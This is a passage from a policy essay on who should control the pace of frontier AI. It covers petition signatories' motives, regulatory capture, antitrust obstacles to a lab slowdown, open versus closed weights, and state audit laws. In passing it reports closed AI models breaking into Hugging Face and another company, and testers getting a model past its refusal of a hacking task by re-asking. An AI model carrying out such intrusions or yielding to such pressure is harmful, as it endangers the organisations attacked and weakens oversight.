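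Seven comments count under both safety and power, and the only one that names a competition concern also counts under power. Perhaps a dozen comments are borderline, so another reader would get slightly different totals, but only a strange reading would put power ahead of safety. About 20 commenters also mentioned a race or competitive pressure, nearly always as a reason companies or countries take risks. A startup founder who fears the leading labs would instead see that competition as protection against them.

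The comments are limited evidence of why the other signatories signed. About 6% of the signatories chose to comment, and all but five of those commenters gave their names. A signatory who hoped a slowdown would hold back a rival would be unlikely to say so beside their employer's name, so the near absence of commercial reasons doesn't prove that nobody had them.

The comments do count against the idea that signatories were repeating a company line. The signatories disagree about what should happen next, and some criticise their own employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Another Google signatory, O'Callahan (2026), rejected the theory that signatories wanted to capture regulators or hype their products in the post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He said that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and suspected that some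 people preferred the cynical explanation because the sincere one was frightening. His evidence is firsthand but limited to his acquaintances.

#### Signing with reservations

Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that "many proposals for a slowdown or pause concentrate power". He signed anyway, because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be a bad one. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, gave a similar reason. Sawyer expected pacing to be extremely difficult and warned that it "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

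This is a good reason to start early, but doing so carries a risk that neither of them mentioned. Once governments can control the pace of AI, they will be more tempted to do it, perhaps for purposes the signatories would hate. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI came closest to raising this worry. He called his endorsement conflicted and said he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" and wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

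Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that if rules covered only public models, labs could keep their most advanced systems for themselves and a few chosen partners, beyond independent scrutiny. In that case, he wrote, "we may slow access without slowing the frontier". This should worry critics concerned with safety as much as those concerned with concentrated power, because the labs would still be building the dangerous systems and fewer outsiders could examine them.

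#### Too soft for some safety critics

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, went through the petition clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its clarity about automated research, but called it "still softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

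Soares also objected to the idea that time would help labs "develop security measures", because he thinks human security measures would be useless against a machine that was rapidly improving itself. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many people would not have signed a petition that used the word "stop".

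They disagree partly about tactics. A softer text attracts chief scientists, whose names may persuade officials, but it also lets a company endorse the petition without accepting that its work might have to stop. Someone who shares Soares's estimate of the danger would consider this a serious defect. Critics of concentrated power object to the same vagueness because nobody can tell from the text who would control the slowdown.

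### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests, often by burdening smaller rivals. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* uses the analogy of drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap generics. In June, Amodei had proposed mandatory testing of models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

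The argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere. It runs roughly like this:

1. Safety rules carry fixed costs, such as audits, security staff and lawyers. A large lab barely notices them, but they can ruin a small one.
2. Officials know less about frontier models than the labs do, so they rely on the leading labs to suggest the tests. The labs suggest tests that their own models can pass and methods that they already use.
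3. A slowdown then freezes the market while those labs are ahead. Challengers can't overtake them, and the leaders keep selling what they have.

#### Fixed costs

If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab that earns $50 billion and 50% from a startup that earns $100 million. The obvious remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size. In an August post on X, Amodei pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier Californian bill. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, because a lab that wanted to burden small rivals would want a low threshold.

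A threshold based on revenue would exempt a lab that has billions from investors but nothing yet for sale. A threshold based on the cost of training a model would cover that lab and still exempt most startups. The fixed-cost argument is fairly weak at the frontier, because a company that can spend billions on training can afford an audit, and the cost of training keeps out far more challengers than the audit would.

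Delay is a more serious problem. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. A long queue would hurt a startup with six months of cash much more than it would hurt Google. Legislators could set a deadline for approval and let a company release its model if officials missed it. Safety critics would dislike that default, but a regulator with enough staff would seldom miss the deadline. The worry about China is harder to address through domestic rules, which is one reason the petition asked for an international effort.

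#### Who writes the tests

If the leading labs write the tests, they could favour themselves without lowering a standard. For example, they might require every developer to monitor how customers use its models. A company that sells access through its own servers can do this easily, but one that publishes its models for download can't. The requirement might be justified, but the companies that benefit from it shouldn't decide whether it is.

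A public body could set the tests instead, publish its reasons and hear appeals from companies that think a test is unfair. It would still need information from the labs and would probably hire some of their former staff, so outsiders would have to watch it closely. In the same post, Amodei also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government regulator. A similar body for AI would have expertise and could move quickly, but it would bring the industry closer to writing its own rules. Its independence would depend on who funded it and who appointed its board.

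In September the White House chose a still weaker measure, a voluntary accord on superintelligence that President Trump and six AI companies signed. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord for encouraging steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised. Evaluators who see a lab's work every day are useful, but under a voluntary accord the lab can stop letting them in.

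Two weeks earlier, Dave Karpf had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a dangerous race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want Amodei to hold so much power, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This is probably the clearest case of a power critic agreeing with a safety critic about the problem but not about who should fix it.

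#### Freezing the ranking

Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger's scores 90, and each lab gains 10 points a year. The challenger is a year behind. If a rule halves every lab's speed, the gap is still 10 points, but the challenger needs two years to reach the leader's present score. A uniform slowdown would therefore favour the leader.

Amodei says that Anthropic would prefer to limit only the very best models, not those catching up. In the same example, the leader would gain 5 points a year and the challenger 10, so the challenger would catch up after two years. He argues that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", and the example supports this. But once level, the challenger would face the same limit and couldn't pull ahead by building a better model. It would have to compete on price, reputation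 and existing customers, where the leader probably has an advantage.

This design also creates a problem for safety critics, because it slows the frontier but lets more labs reach it, and each additional lab might be careless. Someone who worries mainly about accidents might prefer the uniform slowdown, which keeps the group of leaders smaller, even though it protects their position. The two groups can therefore disagree about the best rule even when they agree that the leading labs should slow down.

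Either design fails unless it also covers labs' internal use of their models. Otherwise, the leading lab could release nothing new for a year, use its unreleased models to do research and finish the year further ahead. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and embedded evaluators could check whether labs were obeying them. Of all the protections against capture, a limit on internal use would probably hold the leaders back most, because they have the best models to do research with. Whether a lab supports such a limit is therefore better evidence of its motives than whether it supports audits.

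### Why competition law gets in the way

If the labs agreed among themselves to slow down, without the government's involvement, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly comes close to an agreement to restrict output.

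A stated public purpose doesn't show that an agreement between competitors protects the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls under an arrangement they had presented as cooperative research. The *Professional Engineers* case of 1978 is an even bigger problem for the labs. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The usual case for a coordinated slowdown is that competition makes AI unsafe, so an American court may be unable to accept the labs' most sincere argument.

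They could instead argue, for instance, that common safety standards help customers to trust AI and so enlarge the market. That might work for shared tests or warnings about attacks, but it is much less convincing for an agreement not to build a better model. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the US competition agencies that collaboration on AI can be good for competition, and that the central question is whether it harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A shared limit on progress would be hard to defend by that standard, even to sympathetic judges.

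The agencies had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Even a small risk of prosecution can discourage a cautious company. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already deters labs from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading lab as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

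#### The exemption the labs want

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging, and will require government support". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted an American antitrust waiver. It adds that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one, so an American waiver might not be enough for companies that operate worldwide. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

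Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit alleges that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because chief executives can publicly favour the same policy, and even copy each other's precautions, without breaking the law.

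Congress has considered only a narrow exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July to protect labs that share information about threats. Under the bill, a lab could warn its rivals about a new kind of attack with less fear of legal trouble, but an agreement to slow down seems to fall well outside the bill's scope.

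For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition experts in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the report is useful for its arguments but doesn't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

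Such a letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so it would help less than it seems. The four consumers could still have sued, and a company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Only Congress could reliably remove that risk. Several contributors did not trust Congress to write a sensible exemption, so they recommended a remedy that leaves the labs partly exposed to lawsuits. They may think this is the right result, because the threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that would stop a safety agreement from becoming a cartel.

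*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". That motive is hard to prove, and the legal obstacle is real either way. A better reason for suspicion is that an exemption would lift a legal restraint on the labs just as they began to coordinate. If Congress grants one, it could require the labs to publish any agreement, keep prices and customers out of it, and admit outside monitors. It could also have the exemption expire after a year or two unless legislators renew it.

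The labs could also avoid the problem by asking for a law. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so the petition was legally much safer than a private pact. If Congress itself set a limit on pace, the labs would need no waiver to comply. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred legislation, arguing that major developers had already proved they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own. Critics of concentrated power should usually prefer it too, provided the law also restrains the officials who apply it.

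### A test case: American control over model releases

The US government already influences when labs release their best models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities resembled those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. Companies can't safely release a frontier model if officials object, and Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system in an October analysis.

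Such a system hurt the leading labs, although the simple capture argument implies that it should have helped them. Anthropic lost several weeks of sales of its best models, and OpenAI lost time in a close race. Amodei nevertheless wrote in August that he was "very supportive" of the government's reported approach, which included testing before release, though he wanted to see the details. His support for a policy that had just cost his company money is some evidence that he was sincere. But a startup with one model might not survive a few weeks of lost sales as a lab of Anthropic's size can.

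The system also falls short of the standards that would make a slowdown fair. Officials made the decisions, so the labs weren't writing their own tests, but nobody outside could see the tests. Nolan described the government's approach in July as restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency". In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company can't appeal effectively against a standard it hasn't seen, but it can hire people who know the officials, which is much easier for the largest labs.

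Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out worse motives. The government had already clashed with Anthropic over the Pentagon's contract terms, and Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had alerted officials to a flaw in Fable 5. The restrictions may have been entirely justified, and outsiders could check if the government published its criteria and gave its reasons in writing.

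Safety critics also have reason to be dissatisfied, because the framework concerns models that a lab intends to release. It would probably have missed the research prototype that helped to break into Hugging Face.

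## Should the most capable models be openly available?

American officials were able to force Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because users could reach it only through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. They couldn't have done this to an open-weight model, because other people would already have had copies. Critics of concentrated power, and founders who fear a gatekeeper, usually see this limit on government control as the great merit of open weights, while many safety critics see it as the main reason to keep the most capable models closed.

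### What a developer gives up

A lab guards against misuse of a closed model largely through controls outside the model itself. It screens requests and answers with separate programs, watches for suspicious patterns of use, bans customers who misuse the model and repairs its safeguards when someone gets around them. If these measures fail, it can switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's weights, because they all depend on controlling access.

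An openly released model keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it, such as refusing harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often train that behaviour out. When the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

Very large models are a partial exception. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most people will therefore rent K3 from a hosting company, which could monitor their use, although a determined attacker can look for a host that doesn't.

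### Kimi K3 and the copying allegation

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched its K3 model on 16 July and promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot's own tests generally put K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) found that K3 cost half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models at the time.

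On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post). Beijing calls such accusations "groundless". Outsiders can't check Kratsios's claim, but if Moonshot did copy Fable, it probably did so late in K3's training. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before K3 appeared, because the export controls had taken it offline for much of June. Moonshot may also have copied earlier versions of Claude, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

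Distillation probably doesn't explain all of K3's ability. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst who said the model contained "genuine algorithmic innovations". American companies had also been learning from Moonshot. Thinking Machines used outputs from the earlier Kimi K2.5 to refine one of its own models, and the coding company Cursor built a model on top of K2.5.

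The allegation is less relevant to open weights than it first appears, because Moonshot could have distilled Fable and kept the resulting model private, and a lab can publish weights without having distilled another lab's model. The White House drew roughly this distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that it backed open models while threatening sanctions over covert, large-scale distillation.

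### The letter and its signatories

Four days before the open-weights letter was published, reports appeared that Washington was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia published the original letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July with 25 signatories, and Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

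The signatories argue that open models let organisations use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. They add that customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one supplier, and that competition spreads the gains from AI. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer can't control them after release. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can also "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI's experience over the summer supports that last point, since its closed models broke into another company and the public learned of the first warning signs two months late.

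The signatories asked policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not confuse ordinary distillation with theft, but none promised to release a model.

Most of them would gain from what they asked for:

| What they sell | Signatories include | What open models do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Create more buyers of hardware |
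| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Create more customers who rent machines to run models |
| Software built on AI models | Replit, Notion, Zoom | Lower their costs and make suppliers easier to replace |
| Open models, or a place to share them | Mistral, Hugging Face | Supply their main business |
| Closed frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Put pressure on their prices |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that these interests explain more than the talk of democracy and American leadership does. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which customers would welcome. Nvidia would also sell many of the chips if the government paid for more computing power. Only the last row of the table doesn't fit the pattern. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and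 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold a closed frontier model, which is true only if Meta's new paid models don't count.

#### OpenAI on both sides

Days before OpenAI signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. The company hadn't said how that framework would work. In a post on X, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

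These statements are compatible if OpenAI wants to allow open release of models weaker than its best and have the government test the strongest ones. The company has behaved that way. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes a release that kept OpenAI's most valuable technology private. OpenAI could sign the letter without changing its position, because a company can oppose "premature" restrictions and still favour later ones. Forlini suggests OpenAI had another reason to sign, because it had just had to clear GPT-5.6 with the government and may not want officials deciding which models companies can offer.

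Openness can also serve a leading lab. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. Altman wrote that such a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Some open releases may therefore hurt challengers, since a startup can't easily raise money to build what a richer rival gives away.

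#### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July Amodei published the company's position, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with the letter that they widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

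His main fear is itself about concentrated power, that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. This fear applies whether or not the models are open, and he thinks the most dangerous one might be a secret model trained for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open weights can make these risks worse, but argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

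Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. All three would probably also slow Anthropic's cheaper competitors. But he opposed the ban that would have protected American labs most directly, which is some evidence against the accusation that he only wanted protection from competition.

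The third measure is closer to a ban on open models than it sounds. Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing, quoted in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*, would give the government "the power to block or deter deployment" of models judged too risky. A closed model can pass such a test with the help of its safeguards, as Fable 5 might by sending risky biology requests to a weaker model. An open model would have to be safe even without safeguards, because users can remove them. If a model is dangerous without safeguards, the same rule would let Anthropic sell it but stop Moonshot or Meta from publishing it. That might be the right result, because the open version is riskier. Amodei says testing should settle whether an open model's risks can be reduced, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that may help.

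### What release offers

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Scientists can study a closed model's answers, but they usually can't look inside it, retrain it or check that it will be the same next month. AISI says some of its research depends on having weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Such research is the strongest reason for a safety critic to want some open models, though it doesn't obviously require the most dangerous ones to be open.

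Open models' lower prices are well documented. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, summarising Hugging Face's autumn report, lists GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50. But running a model takes skill and hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in a survey of developers that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and that the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that weakness.

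Someone who has a model's weights can keep using it after its developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. Strike48, the startup that built on particular Claude models and then lost access to them, could have kept using them if it had had the weights. But having one model's weights doesn't guarantee access to the next model, as Meta's customers have learned. Mozilla also reports that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of those eight. A founder who uses open models to avoid depending on OpenAI and Anthropic comes to depend on a few Chinese companies to keep publishing the weights of new models.

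The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that defenders need open models. When the company tried to analyse its attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so it ran open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Closed labs could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, but they would still have to handle requests made during an attack by organisations that hadn't expected to need approval. Some victims also won't want to send sensitive logs to another company.

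### What release risks

By late 2026 attackers were using open models too. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to models through APIs, the interfaces that software uses to reach them. Because attackers can also get capable models this way, the NCSC's explanation doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

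The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. This offers some reassurance to supporters of open weights. But many organisations have left the same weaknesses in place for years, and attacks that exploit them can do as much damage as attacks that use new methods. A senior NCSC staff member has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

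Low prices also help attackers. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested K3 on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

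K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repeated attempts on a real network create a lot of detectable activity, and the NCSC says current tools are fairly easy to detect.

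On this evidence, open models have helped make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, and better security could prevent most of the harm. The same evidence is a poor guide to what would happen if someone published a model as capable as the best closed ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two closed models beat AISI's hardest hacking test. Both were versions of OpenAI's Astra, which AISI tested with its safeguards off.

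AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, open models will reach Astra's level in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

Amodei worries more about biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but he points out that a pandemic virus might spread long before anyone could make and distribute a defence, which takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument about defenders is weak here, because giving both sides the same model doesn't help if attacking is so much faster than defending. Open models may also start with weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

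#### Open weights and a slowdown

Safety critics also fear that open release would make a slowdown impossible. If closed labs paused for a year and open developers kept their pace, a gap of four to seven months between them would disappear, and nobody could stop the use of models already in circulation. But open developers might not keep their pace, particularly if they learn partly by copying the leaders. They also need many chips to train each new model. A government that can't recall K3 could still stop the training of a more capable successor.

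Ball makes nearly the opposite argument. In posts summarised by The AI Daily Brief, he called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on AI. A lab will struggle to recover billions of dollars in training costs if a free model does nearly as well a few months later. Some safety critics might welcome a slowdown, but nobody would control this one, and the existing models would remain available to anyone.

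### Between open and closed

Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban during the summer and declined it. That left room for arrangements between full release and none.

A lab could publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, so that defenders could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before everyone else gets it. The lag between closed and open models already works a little like this by accident, and AISI calls it "preparation time". The delay has to be longer than the defence takes. Six months might be enough for a major software company, but it won't help an organisation that never installs the fixes, and it is far too short for pandemic defences. Founders would get a cheap model they could keep, though always an old one. Safety would remain a concern, because a late release is just as irreversible. Legislators could make release depend on a test at the end of the delay,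 but they would need to publish the criteria so that a lab couldn't postpone release indefinitely.

Vetted access suits safety critics much better. Approved researchers and defenders could study a model, or even its weights on secure computers, while the lab could still withdraw it. Project Glasswing did something similar for organisations defending their software. Vetted access would meet most of the need for independent research, but it would do almost nothing for a startup that wants a cheaper supplier, since permission to study a model doesn't include permission to build a business on it. Someone would also still decide who gets access, so critics of concentrated power will object, as they did to Glasswing.

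Governments could also pay for a frontier model. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, wants something larger, and Konwinski's research commons could produce a frontier model. Critics worried about competition would gain the most, because a public developer could offer a strong model at cost and wouldn't compete with its own customers. But a public project that couldn't match the labs' spending and fell two years behind would put little pressure on their prices.

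Safety critics would see another frontier developer, one that might publish its weights. If it kept the weights private to prevent misuse, officials would control their own frontier model. That would not reassure people who followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

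## What all three groups ask for

Critics in the three groups mostly agree that labs should disclose more about their models, though they disagree about whether labs should publish the models themselves. The California Legislature (2025) justified its disclosure law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, by writing that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", which is close to a list of what the three groups want. All three also have reason to want independent audits and someone outside each lab who can hold its leaders to their promises.

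| Measure | Safety motive | Power motive | Competition motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal models and incidents | Reveals hazards before a release | Reveals what a lab's leaders can do that others can't | Reveals whether a lab keeps better models for its own products |
| Independent audits | Test whether precautions exist and work | Replace trust in executives with evidence | Stop a careless lab from claiming the same standards at lower cost |
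| Outside checks on leaders | Someone can object to a rushed launch | Leaders answer to someone they didn't choose | Customers and rivals have somewhere to appeal |

### How each measure would work

If labs had to report every powerful model they used internally, safety critics would have known about the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Power critics would know how long only a few executives had been able to use a new hacking tool. Startups would know whether a lab's own products ran on a better model than the one they could rent. After Anthropic launched Claude Design, outsiders could answer that question only because a developer recorded the product's network traffic.

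*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication has limits, because labs have good reasons to keep some details confidential and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret the rest. It also argues that nobody should rely on companies "checking their own homework". The paper proposes that independent experts inspect a lab's models, security, training records and decisions, interview its staff, and publish their conclusions without revealing confidential details. The contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who has worried about concentrated power since 2023, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who later joined OpenAI. The two rarely appear on the same side in regulation debates, though neither necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

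Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They consider the lowest level the best current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The top two aren't yet feasible. Audits today are therefore better at catching a lab that has neglected its precautions than one that is lying, which should worry power critics more than most.

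Who pays the auditor also matters. The paper cites a field experiment by Esther Duflo and others in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

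Outside checks on leaders are the least developed of the three demands, partly because each group has a different outsider in mind. Safety critics want a technical expert who can stop a launch. Power critics want someone the public can ultimately remove, and a startup that has lost access to a model wants a quick, cheap appeal. One regulator could do all three jobs, but it would then hold much of the power that worries the power critics.

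### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these demands into law. Their laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

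| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Critical incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
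| Names of large owners | Not required | Required | Required |

All three laws require the largest labs to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Labs must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor must assess whether the lab has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The second assessment is the closest any of the three laws comes to an outside check on a lab's leaders. The auditor can't own a stake in the lab, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the lab picks the auditor and pays it, which is roughly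 the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

#### Who supported them

A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The first two campaign on AI safety, while the third focuses mainly on economic power. The law reflects that mixture by also ordering a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers who can't afford a lab's resources, though this provision takes effect only if legislators fund it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules.

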